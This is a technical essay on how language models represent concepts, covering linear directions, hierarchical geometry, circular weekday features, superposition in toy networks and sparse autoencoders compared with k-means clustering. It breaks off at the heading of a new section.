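Researchers who compare networks with human categories look for groups of nearby points, but most who study the insides of language models look for directions. They usually assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, which says that a network represents a concept as a direction, and that the concept's strength in an activation is how far the activation lies along that direction. The idea goes back to the parallel differences between word vectors in word2vec, but the name became common only recently. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found the name in two papers from 2022 and 447 from 2025.

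The hypothesis has known exceptions if it means that every concept is a direction. For example, the days of the week form a circle. If it means only that some concepts are directions, nothing could refute it, because defenders can say the hypothesis never covered whichever concept turns out to be an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset.

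One example is a network trained on moves in Othello. Researchers tried to read the board position from the network's activations with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The network did represent the board, but in terms that suited its task of predicting moves.

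### Three versions of the hypothesis

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the first formal account. They separated three things that people had meant by "linear":

- **Paired words.** The step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept from an activation, for example whether the next word will be English or French.
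- **Intervention.** Adding a fixed *steering vector* to an activation changes the concept and leaves unrelated ones alone. After "He is the", for example, it might make the model favour "queen" over "king".

These versions are related at the model's last step. The model has an output vector for every word it can predict, and scores each word by taking the dot product of that vector and the final activation h. The logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is therefore h · (queen − king), so the difference between the two output vectors is a probe for that choice. If other male–female pairs have parallel differences, the same probe works for all of them.

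The best vector for steering a model from one word to another may not be the difference between the words' vectors. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the vector from "king" to "queen" is (1, 0) and the vector from "king" to its French translation "roi" is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 but leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged, so it is the better steering vector.

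Park, Choe and Veitch solve this by measuring angles differently. They call two concepts *causally separable* if either can change without affecting the other, as sex and language can, and define a *causal inner product* that puts such concepts at right angles. With this product, the probe and the steering vector for a concept coincide. In practice, they replace a·b with aᵀMb, where M is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the output vectors' entries vary together. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) sets out this formula, which amounts to rescaling the space until the vocabulary is spread equally in every direction, a step called *whitening*.

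In the language model LLaMA-2, they found directions for sex, plurals, translation between languages, and countries and capitals, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method needs concepts with two opposite values and pairs of single words that express them. Truthfulness has no such pairs, and one pair can differ in several concepts at once. The theory also applies only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

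*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts versions of the hypothesis by which changes to the space they treat as only changing its description. If one layer doubles an entry of its output and the next layer compensates, the matching entry of a steering vector must double to have the same effect, but that of a probe must halve to give the same reading. Researchers store both as lists with the same number of entries and often use one in place of the other, which is safe only if they have also chosen how to measure lengths and angles.

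Their analysis matters for clusters because clusters depend on which points are close together. A probe can give the same readings after any reversible stretching or skewing of the space if it is adjusted to match, but cosines, right angles and nearest neighbours survive only rotation and uniform scaling. Evidence from probes therefore avoids much of the trouble over choosing a distance, but only because a probe doesn't measure closeness.

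### A boundary without a gap

A direction orders every point by one property, so a probe can work perfectly even when that property doesn't occur together with several others, as a cluster requires.

A concept can have a direction even if the things it applies to don't form a cluster. For example, 100 animals could be plotted as dots on an evenly spaced ten-by-ten grid, where the column gives an animal's size and the row gives its tameness. "Large" then has a direction, across the columns, and a vertical line between the fifth and sixth columns separates all the small animals from the large ones. But those two columns are as close together as any other neighbouring columns, so the large animals don't form a separate cluster.

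The same dots could instead form two blocks, one at the bottom left and one at the top right, each five columns wide and five rows high, with two dots at every crossing. Every column still contains ten dots, so a probe for size gives the same set of readings as before. But now all the large animals are tame and all the small ones are wild. The full grid is like belt A in the blegg factory, and the two blocks are an extreme form of belt B.

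The difference shows up only when the two properties are combined. If we add each dot's column number to its row number, the most common total on the full grid is 11, shared by ten dots. In the two blocks, no dot has a total of 11, and the totals bunch around 6 and 16. So a gap in the readings along some combined direction is good evidence of grouping, but a probe's accuracy is not.

A probe's accuracy can be meaningless if researchers test it on the same points they used to fit it. In a space of d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide almost any d + 1 points in any way, including ways that make no sense. In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) used probes to tell animal words from plant words by their whitened output vectors. The error rate was 12% in the small model Phi-2 and 9% in Gemma-2-2B. When they mixed the two sets of words at random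 as a control, the error rate rose to about 50%. The models' output vectors therefore distinguish animals from plants, but the error rates don't show whether the space between the two groups is thinly populated.

### Categories as corners

Unlike "male", whose opposite is "female", "animal" has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the earlier account to such concepts by giving each one a vector whose length matters as well as its direction. A set of alternatives then forms a *simplex*, the simplest shape with that many corners. Two alternatives make a line segment, three (such as mammal, bird and fish) make a triangle, and four make a tetrahedron.

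They also derived a rule for hierarchies. Turning a fish into a bird should not make it any more or less of an animal, so the difference between the two vectors must have no component along the animal vector. These made-up vectors satisfy the rule:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| Animal | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Bird | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| Fish | (2, 0, 1, 0) |
| Mammal | (2, 0, 0, 1) |

The step from fish to bird is (0, 1, −1, 0), which leaves the first coordinate at 2. The step from animal to bird is (0, 1, 0, 0), which is at right angles to the animal vector. In general, a subcategory's vector is its parent's vector plus an offset at right angles to the parent's vector.

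This would be better evidence for the cluster view than a collection of separate directions. Words for birds would share the animal part and the bird part, so they would tend to lie closer to one another than to words for fish, which would share only the animal part with them. Words for plants lack the animal part, so they would tend to lie farther from both. This would form clusters within clusters, much like Yudkowsky's map of robins and sparrows.

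Park and colleagues tested their theory with WordNet, a hand-built database that links English nouns by the relation "is a kind of". They estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3, then compared the cosine similarities between the vectors with the concepts' distances in WordNet, using shuffled vectors as a control. They report that the results support the theory.

### Right angles that come for free

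Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the right angles and simplices arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. An earlier LessWrong post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reported finding the same right angles "practically everywhere".

The objection is strong. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, like Gemma 2B's, about 95% of randomly chosen pairs of directions are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. The simplex is no more surprising, because any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and larger sets of points similarly form simplices when there are enough dimensions.

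The right angle between a subcategory's offset and its parent can result from how researchers build the vectors, although it looks harder to get by accident. Suppose the words "robin", "Tuesday", "spoon" and "oak" have vectors of length one, all at right angles to one another, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The parent category contains all four words, and a nonsense subcategory contains "robin" and "Tuesday". The parent is then at (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), the subcategory at (½, ½, 0, 0), and the offset between them is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). The dot product of the offset and the parent is zero, so even this nonsense subcategory produces a right angle. Park and colleagues' estimates are more elaborate than averages, but their subcategories also share words with their parents. Whitening adds to the problem because it can push unrelated vectors towards right angles, as Golechha and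 colleagues showed.

Park and colleagues had also run a control that replaced each true parent's vector with a random one, which did not give a right angle. Lee and colleagues explain that this control is little help because it would give the same result whatever the model had learned. A random vector r is nearly at right angles to the subcategory's vector v, so if the two have equal length, the cosine between v − r and r is about −0.71, whereas a right angle has a cosine of 0.

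Models may still have hierarchies despite this objection. Ma and Wolfinger's random mixtures were harder to separate than animals and plants, which high dimensions alone can't explain. But the right angles are poor evidence of hierarchy. A convincing test needs vectors without the overlap that comes merely from one category containing another.

### Hierarchies from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, avoid the overlap by using each word's own vector. They observe that words close together in WordNet tend to occur together in text. For instance, "tree" occurs with "plant" more than with "organism". From this they derive which contrasts should dominate the word vectors.

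In the curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to a family of organism words, each extra step in the hierarchy multiplies the association between two words by about 0.29. Among "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", each word has an association of 1.967 with itself, 0.166 with its sibling two steps away, and 0.014 with each word on the other branch, four steps away. For these four words alone, the contrast between animals and plants has a strength of 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105, and the contrast between bird and fish has a strength of 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. The broad division is therefore stronger than the narrow one. In a larger hierarchy, each level of branching is also weaker than the one above.

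Nava and Wyart found this ordering in word2vec vectors for many sampled parts of WordNet, and again in Gemma 2B's output vectors. The hierarchy is real, but a language model doesn't need a special mechanism to produce it, and it may arise because people write about birds and fish together more often than about birds and trees. Lee and colleagues describe a related finding for facts. Linear maps from one thing to another appeared for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for those whose members occur together less often, such as companies and their chief executives.

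A simplex could also come partly from the training task of choosing between words. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews theories that treat predicting the next word as a soft form of classification. They derive a geometry similar to neural collapse, in which training on labels moves the representations of image classes to the corners of a simplex. Both explanations are compatible with clusters in the world, which could be why the words occur together, but neither requires them.

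### Longer names and middle layers

The WordNet test used only the output vectors of single words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to names such as "Babe Ruth" and to the models' intermediate layers. The study used five hierarchies (places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics) and four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and kept only the facts that each model got right in a multiple-choice test.

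For prompts such as "Osaka is part of", the researchers used a linear map to approximate how the model gets from its activation for "Osaka" to its activation for "Japan". Running this map backwards gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For places, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

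They asked two things of each direction: whether it identified the right parent, and whether it could change the model's answer. To change the answer for Paris, for example, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" and added the one for "part of Germany", then checked whether the model now considered Germany more likely than France. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, along with those for a simpler method that uses the average activation of a parent's members as its direction:

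| Hierarchy | Right parent, average | Right parent, linear map | Answer changed, average | Answer changed, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 41% | 68% | 42% | 67% |
| Research topics | 29% | 52% | 5% | 35% |
| People | 47% | 89% | 10% | 65% |
| Organisations | 35% | 93% | 7% | 57% |
| Organisms | 44% | 72% | 18% | 57% |

The average of a category's members is the centre of its cluster, so the poor results for averages are some evidence against the idea that each category is a compact ball of activations. This evidence isn't decisive, because the test multiplied vectors together instead of measuring distances to the centres. The linear map worked best with only 150–250 dimensions, out of several thousand. Within that smaller space, the directions for parents formed groups by branch, with African places apart from Asian ones, and spread out by level within each branch. K-means on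 the full activations could miss these groups if most of the other dimensions carry unrelated information.

In one case, the method correctly assigned the dolphin to the cetaceans, but at the next level up it chose fish instead of mammals. This mistake recalls Davis's dolphins, which cluster with fish or with mammals depending on the dimensions chosen.

Sakata and colleagues also fitted maps on one hierarchy and tried them on another. The maps often still identified the right parents, but they largely failed to change the model's answers. The same gap can appear within a single hierarchy. On a set of facts that all four models got right, the maps for Qwen3 14B identified the right parent of an organism 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time.

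### Seven days around a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days of the week around a circle, and the twelve months around another. A single direction can't represent the weekly cycle, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circles like these for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. Other researchers have reported spirals for numbers and the periodic table. Yao and colleagues consider circles compatible with a broader linear hypothesis, in which a concept can occupy a plane instead of a line.

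Engels and colleagues thought that the circle represented time continuously, since mentioning an early hour moved a day's activation slightly towards the day before. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this and concluded that the circle is seven separate states. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day, drew a smooth ring through the seven averages, and then moved activations around the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day's average and quickly between averages. They found similar results in two other models.

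Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. Mentioning the hour moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as much. Pushing an activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, but pushing it off the ring, in a direction taken from the difference between early and late hours, changed the prediction by one or two hours. Neither uncertainty between two days nor ordinary writing, sampled from web pages in nearly 50,000 excerpts, filled the gaps.

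The weekday activations form dense groups with almost nothing between them, as the cluster view predicts, though a smooth ring drawn through the seven averages had hidden this. But each day has its own word, and the researchers mostly read the activations at that word, so the inputs were already divided into seven kinds. The week is also a human convention, even if shops and schools then make Sundays different from Mondays. The weekday clusters therefore show that a model can learn sharply separated groups from text, but not that those groups exist in nature.

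### Convex regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gave another geometrical account of concepts in *Conceptual Spaces*, several years before Yudkowsky's essays. His spaces have dimensions that matter to perception and thought, such as hue, brightness and size. He proposed that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions of these spaces. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points is also inside it. If two shades are both red, for example, every shade between them should be red too. Convex regions arise when each concept has a prototype and every object belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest.

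Convexity and density are different requirements. Each half of the evenly dotted graph paper is convex but no denser than its surroundings, while a crescent-shaped cluster of points is dense but not convex. Gärdenfors's account therefore allows useful concepts for properties that vary smoothly, such as colour, where there would be little to draw a boundary around under Yudkowsky's rule.

The last layer of a language model contains convex regions because of how the model computes next-word probabilities. The region for "dog" contains all the final activations for which "dog" is the most likely next word. For each other word, a flat boundary separates the activations that make "dog" more likely than that word from those that make it less likely. The region is everything on the "dog" side of all these boundaries, so it must be convex. Ma and Wolfinger base their account of concepts on these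 regions, treating "dog" as one region and "pet" as several joined together. A single word's region would also be convex in an untrained network with random output vectors, so its convexity is no evidence for Gärdenfors. A joined region such as "pet" need not be convex, so it is a more informative test.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds convex regions from attributes instead. Each attribute, such as having feathers or being able to fly, has a direction and a threshold. A concept's region is where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. This strict version restates the classical view of definitions in geometrical terms and has the same problem, since a definition of birds that requires flight excludes penguins. Xiong therefore replaces the strict thresholds with degrees of membership, which moves the account closer to typicality.

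Days of the week are an awkward case for Gärdenfors. A single day could occupy a convex region, and the stable zones that Gupta and colleagues found extend inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel. But the point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies inside the ring, where no day belongs. Gärdenfors could reply that "between" should follow the circle, as it does for hues, so that Tuesday and Wednesday lie between them. This preserves the order of the days, but the arcs between neighbouring days still don't correspond to anything the model uses.

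### What steering adds

A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but the model may never use it. For example, the time of day shifted activations systematically, and a probe could have detected those shifts, but pushing activations along the same path barely changed the predicted hour. Steering is therefore better evidence of what the model uses. When replacing "part of France" with "part of Germany" changes the answer, the model's computation depends on something along those directions.

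Steering also has a weakness, because it can push activations to points that no real text produces. The smooth ring through the activations for the days of the week passes through such points, and the model still gives an answer at them. An intervention is more persuasive if it moves an activation to where other real activations lie and doesn't change unrelated answers.

Successful steering supports claim 2, that a learner will find groupings without being told them, and shows that the learner also uses them. It is much weaker evidence for claim 1, that the groupings exist in the data about the world. If a model were trained on superstitious writing about wiggins (people with green eyes and black hair), adding a wiggin direction to its activation for a sailor might make it predict a shipwreck, but real people with those features would be no worse at sailing.

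## Storing more features than dimensions

Each activation in Gemma 2B, a small language model, has 2,048 entries. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, the model could represent at most 2,048 concepts, and people write about far more things than that. The usual explanation for how a model could represent more is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog.

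*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea to research on word embeddings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a proof that the single vector for an ambiguous word such as "bank" is roughly the sum of one vector per sense, weighted by how often people use each sense. The proof assumes a simple model of how text arises. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration that trained networks store more features than they have dimensions, using networks small enough to inspect completely.

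### Squeezing features through a narrow layer

The toy network receives a list x of n made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of learned weights with a column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the compressed space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction. The *bias* b adds a learned constant to each result, and the *rectifier*, ReLU, turns negative results into zero. Training reduces the average over inputs of

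L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. Without the rectifier, the network never gains by storing more than m features, so it keeps the m most important ones and drops the rest.

The rectifier changes this when features are sparse. With two dimensions and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, Elhage and colleagues found that the features' directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81.

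Suppose the features are topics that a passage might mention. Going round the pentagon, they are cooking, chess, volcanoes, opera and tax. If the directions have length one, these are the dot products for three passages, before the bias and the rectifier:

| Topic | Cooking only | Cooking and chess | Cooking and volcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| Chess | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
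| Volcanoes | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Opera | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Tax | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Readings that come from other features are called *interference*. For the passage about cooking only, the rectifier removes the two readings of −0.81 without changing the reading for cooking, but the readings of 0.31 for chess and tax remain. A negative bias can remove those too, but it also lowers the reading for cooking. The network can offset this by lengthening its directions. With directions of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, cooking at full strength comes back as 1 and every other topic as 0, but a passing mention of cooking, at strength 0.5, comes back as only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks use both adjustments, with only a slight bias.

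Interference is harder to remove when two topics appear together. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026) with two neighbouring features, the reading is 1.31 instead of 1. That error is modest, but the result is much worse for the passage about cooking and volcanoes, where the strongest reading is for chess, a topic that isn't in the passage. Such mistakes do little harm overall because any given pair of topics appears together in only one passage in 400.

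### Which features the network keeps

Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with two features that are each 0 or 1 and one dimension to store them in. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store them in opposite directions, with positive numbers for the first and negative numbers for the second. Storing both fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out. If each is present with probability p, the average error is p for dropping one and 2p² for keeping both. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.05 and 0.005.

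Importance shifts the balance. If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, dropping it costs Ip and keeping both costs (1 + I)p², so keeping both is better when p is below I/(1 + I). A feature a tenth as important as its partner is therefore worth storing only if the two are each present less than about 9% of the time. (The limit is slightly lower if the network guesses the dropped feature's average value instead of zero.)

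Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features of varying sparsity and importance. They found sharp transitions between three outcomes: the network drops a feature, stores it in dimensions shared with other features, or gives it a dimension of its own. In one experiment, a network had five dimensions for 20 features of steadily decreasing importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important. As the features became sparser, it began to store less important ones in shared dimensions, and eventually the most important ones shared dimensions too.

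How often a feature occurs also affects the arrangement. Making one of the pentagon's five features more common pushed the other four directions away from its own. Making it rarer let them move closer, until the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that directions also adapt to unequal frequencies in toy networks with 10,000 features, and that this reduces the error.

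The toy network's importance weights account for how much a mistake matters, which Yudkowsky's rule for coining words does not. The network therefore represents a rare feature, such as one for tigers, if mistakes about it are weighted heavily enough. In a language model, though, a mistake matters only by how much it worsens word prediction, so the model could fail to represent tigers even if they matter greatly to people living near them.

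### What the angles mean

The toy model arranges features that tend to appear together, such as fur, ears and eyes in photographs, according to how much room it has. With enough room, it puts their directions at right angles. With less, it puts them close together, and with less still, it merges them into one direction that records their sum. Features that rarely or never appear together tend to point in opposite directions.

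The angle between two directions can therefore reflect how the network fits features into fewer dimensions, as well as similarity in meaning. Cooking has a cosine of 0.31 with chess and −0.81 with volcanoes, but the five features are interchangeable, and another training run could swap their directions.

Right angles between feature directions do not count against the cluster view either. Wings and feathers tend to occur together, which is part of what makes *bird* a good category, but a network with enough dimensions would put their directions at right angles. These directions are like the axes of thingspace, and clusters are groups of points in that space. Robins and sparrows have both wings and feathers, so their activations could still lie close together.

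In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took the correlations between features from Wikipedia instead of making them up, as Elhage and colleagues had. They trained the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of text. With 200 dimensions, the words' directions formed distinct groups, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when they added *weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights.

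These groups form because interference can be helpful. A text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so a little interference from "December" often makes the reading for "Christmas" more accurate. The network saves space by letting the representations of such words overlap. In an extreme case, it could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles".

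The months formed a circle, like the one Engels and colleagues found in language models, because January appears with February and December more often than with August. The circle disappeared as the network got wider, while Roman numerals kept their order at greater widths. The groups and circles reflect real correlations in the text, but whether the directions form them depends partly on the network's width. A wide network whose directions form no groups may still have learned the same correlations.

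Geometry can also come from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The city vectors contained a map of the country, although no pair of cities appeared together more often than any other. Here the distances between vectors reflect a real similarity between the cities, their location, because the network needed that information to answer.

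### Evidence from full-size models

Researchers became interested in superposition largely because it would explain *polysemantic neurons*, which are units that each respond to several unrelated things. If the direction for cooking lies along the first of the pentagon's two axes, the first unit responds to all five topics and the second to four.

Neurons can also respond to several features for other reasons. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network can store two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to its neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features don't interfere. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons in networks that have more than enough neurons for their features. Shi and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, taken from Prieto and colleagues, under which the features' directions must overlap and some method must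 still be able to recover each feature's value accurately.

For the opposite pair at p = 0.05, a rectifier recovers about 95% of the variation in each feature, but the best linear readout recovers only half. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network has stored quite well.

The best evidence from full-size models is in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which examined the output vectors of four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Such models typically choose from more than 50,000 words and pieces of words, each with its own vector, but have only a few thousand dimensions, so some of the vectors must overlap. The average squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, and so did the part of the prediction error that depends on that number. The paper's toy model behaves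 this way when it stores all its features with some overlap. If it stores only the common ones, the error depends instead on how often the dropped features occur.

The match is encouraging, but it covers only the last step of each model and treats each word or piece of a word as a feature. The overlap result is also weak evidence by itself, because random vectors have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and argues that designers could prevent it by constraining the architecture. Caution seems right, since nobody has a complete list of a language model's features.

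Some popular accounts also exaggerate how much room there is. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a claim that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 vectors at 88 to 92 degrees from one another, but the most they can hold is 113. This limit follows because, among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of size √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))) or more. Language models can still fit many more nearly perpendicular directions than they have dimensions, because the number that fit within a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and these models have thousands.

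### One activation, many categories

If an activation carries many features at once, it is hard to say which cluster it belongs to. Suppose one direction records whether a word refers to a bird, and another, at right angles and twice as strong, records whether it is French. The French word for "robin" is then at (1, 2), the French word for "table" at (0, 2), the English word "eagle" at (1, 0) and the English word "table" at (0, 0). The French word for "robin" is nearer to the French word for "table" than to "eagle". K-means with two groups would sort the words by language, so the category *bird* would seem to be missing even though the network represents it perfectly.

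This is a good objection to looking for categories by clustering whole activations, but the cluster view allows a thing to belong to more than one cluster. A robin can belong with birds, garden visitors or small warm objects, depending on which dimensions of thingspace someone considers. Similarly, the French robin and the English eagle have the same value along the bird direction.

The objection still has some force because a network's directions overlap. In thingspace, ignoring a dimension removes its influence completely, whereas in superposition other features interfere with every reading. The activation for the passage about cooking and volcanoes points exactly along the direction for chess. If a network stores three features at 120 degrees to one another, an input with all three at equal strength has the same activation as an input with none. Two things that are far apart in thingspace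 can therefore have the same activation in a network, though this should be rare if the network is wide and few features are present at once.

Overlap also creates stray connections between layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these connections as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model's behaviour, rather than its behaviour on one example.

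The other main objection is that what a network stores depends on its size and training data. A narrow network drops features that a wide one keeps, and a different mix of text changes which features are worth keeping. This seems to count against claim 4, that different learners find the same clusters. But if two networks differ only in width, the narrow one should mostly keep the features most useful to both, much as speakers name the biggest clusters first.

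Differences in training data could matter more, since a model trained on legal documents might store concepts for many kinds of contract but none for finches. Wentworth's hypothesis allows for missing concepts like these, but not for two networks that both have the concept *finch* and draw its boundary differently. Merging could cause a similar disagreement, because a narrow network might have one feature where a wider network has two. Measurements can also exaggerate the disagreement. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis in which two networks that arrange identical features differently can look less alike than two that share only some features.

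Superposition also doesn't show whether the stored features are real regularities. The features in the pentagon were independent, so, as with colour and shape on belt A, knowing one gave no information about another. The network still stored them in superposition, which required only that most of them be absent most of the time. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment, the network also stored words in superposition, and those words had real correlations. A language model could presumably also store a feature for unlucky wiggins if enough people wrote about them. Finding superposition therefore neither supports nor weakens claim 1, that the data contain dense clusters.

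### The central unit

Yudkowsky's Network 2 has a single central unit for the category "blegg". A network with many categories and few neurons could represent each category as a direction across many neurons that also respond to other things. Researchers who find no "bird" neuron therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't represent birds, and a neuron that responds to birds may respond to other things too.

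Network 2 stores two categories in one unit, much like the opposite pair in the toy model. A high value of the central unit means blegg and a low value means rube. This works because nothing on the belt is both.

The toy model also suggests when a network would have a direction for a category. If the network has plenty of dimensions, it stores correlated properties separately, and the category may exist only as a group of activations that share those properties, as in Network 1. If dimensions are scarce, it merges the properties into one direction that works rather like a central unit. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that the brain resembles Network 2 because that design is more economical, although the evidence for merging comes from tiny networks with made-up features.

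In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky attributes to the central unit the feeling that there is a further question about whether an object is really a blegg, which someone may have even after learning its colour, shape, texture and contents, and whether it glows. Merging creates a different problem because it discards information about the separate properties. A network that kept only the sum of "blue" and "egg-shaped" could not distinguish a blue cube from a red egg.

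## Sparse dictionaries and clusters as rival descriptions of one network

When a network stores features in overlapping directions, looking at single neurons doesn't reveal them, and k-means on whole activations can miss them too. Since about 2023, researchers have mostly looked for them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary describes an activation as a combination of parts, whereas k-means describes it as one of several kinds. Both can be fitted to the same activations, so it matters for the cluster view which fits better and whether either gives the same results when fitted again.

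### How the dictionary works

In the standard design, as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, an *encoder* takes an activation x and computes an amount for every entry in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

A *decoder* then adds up the entries in those amounts to rebuild the activation:

x′ = W_dec f + b_dec

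Each column of W_dec is one entry, usually an arrow of length one. There are normally far more entries than x has dimensions. In the simplest version, training reduces the average of

L = |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total of the amounts, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest amounts and sets the rest to zero.

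Researchers work out what an entry stands for by reading the passages in which its amount is highest. Many entries are easy to describe, such as one for percent signs or one for adverbs like "often". Researchers can also steer the model with an entry's direction.

### From dictionaries to k-means

Dictionary learning becomes k-means when the encoder may use only one entry per activation, with a coefficient of exactly 1, and entries can have any length. The best entry for an activation is then the nearest one, and the best value for an entry is the average of the activations that use it. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) treats k-means as this special case of dictionary learning, and *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) calls it an extreme case.

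The fixed amount is essential. If the amount can vary, the encoder chooses the entry whose direction is closest to the activation's, regardless of the activation's length. *Dictionary learning of sound speed profiles* (2016) identifies this as a different method, gain-shape vector quantisation. With two groups, k-means puts (3, 4) with (4, 3) and leaves (6, 8) by itself. The method with a variable amount puts (3, 4) with (6, 8), because (6, 8) is exactly twice (3, 4).

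So k-means and the sparse autoencoder belong to one family, and either can give the more compact description, depending on the data. On belt A in the blegg factory, where colour and shape are independent, k-means needs four centres to describe every object, while a dictionary needs only two entries, "blue" and "egg" (a red cube has neither). With ten independent yes/no properties, k-means needs 1,024 centres and the dictionary needs ten entries. But if the ten properties always came in the same two bundles, two centres would be enough, and a dictionary with an entry for each property would be larger than necessary. Activations therefore look more like belt A when they need many entries at once, and more like a world of distinct kinds when one entry mostly accounts for them.

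The size of the dictionary complicates this test. The penalized total for an activation at (1, 1) is 2 if the dictionary builds it from (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 1.41 if one entry points straight at it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that a dictionary with unlimited entries therefore does best with one entry for each *ray* of data, meaning each direction in which activations lie from a central point. With enough entries, the penalty turns a description by parts back into a kind of clustering, even if the parts are real.

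### Splitting and absorption

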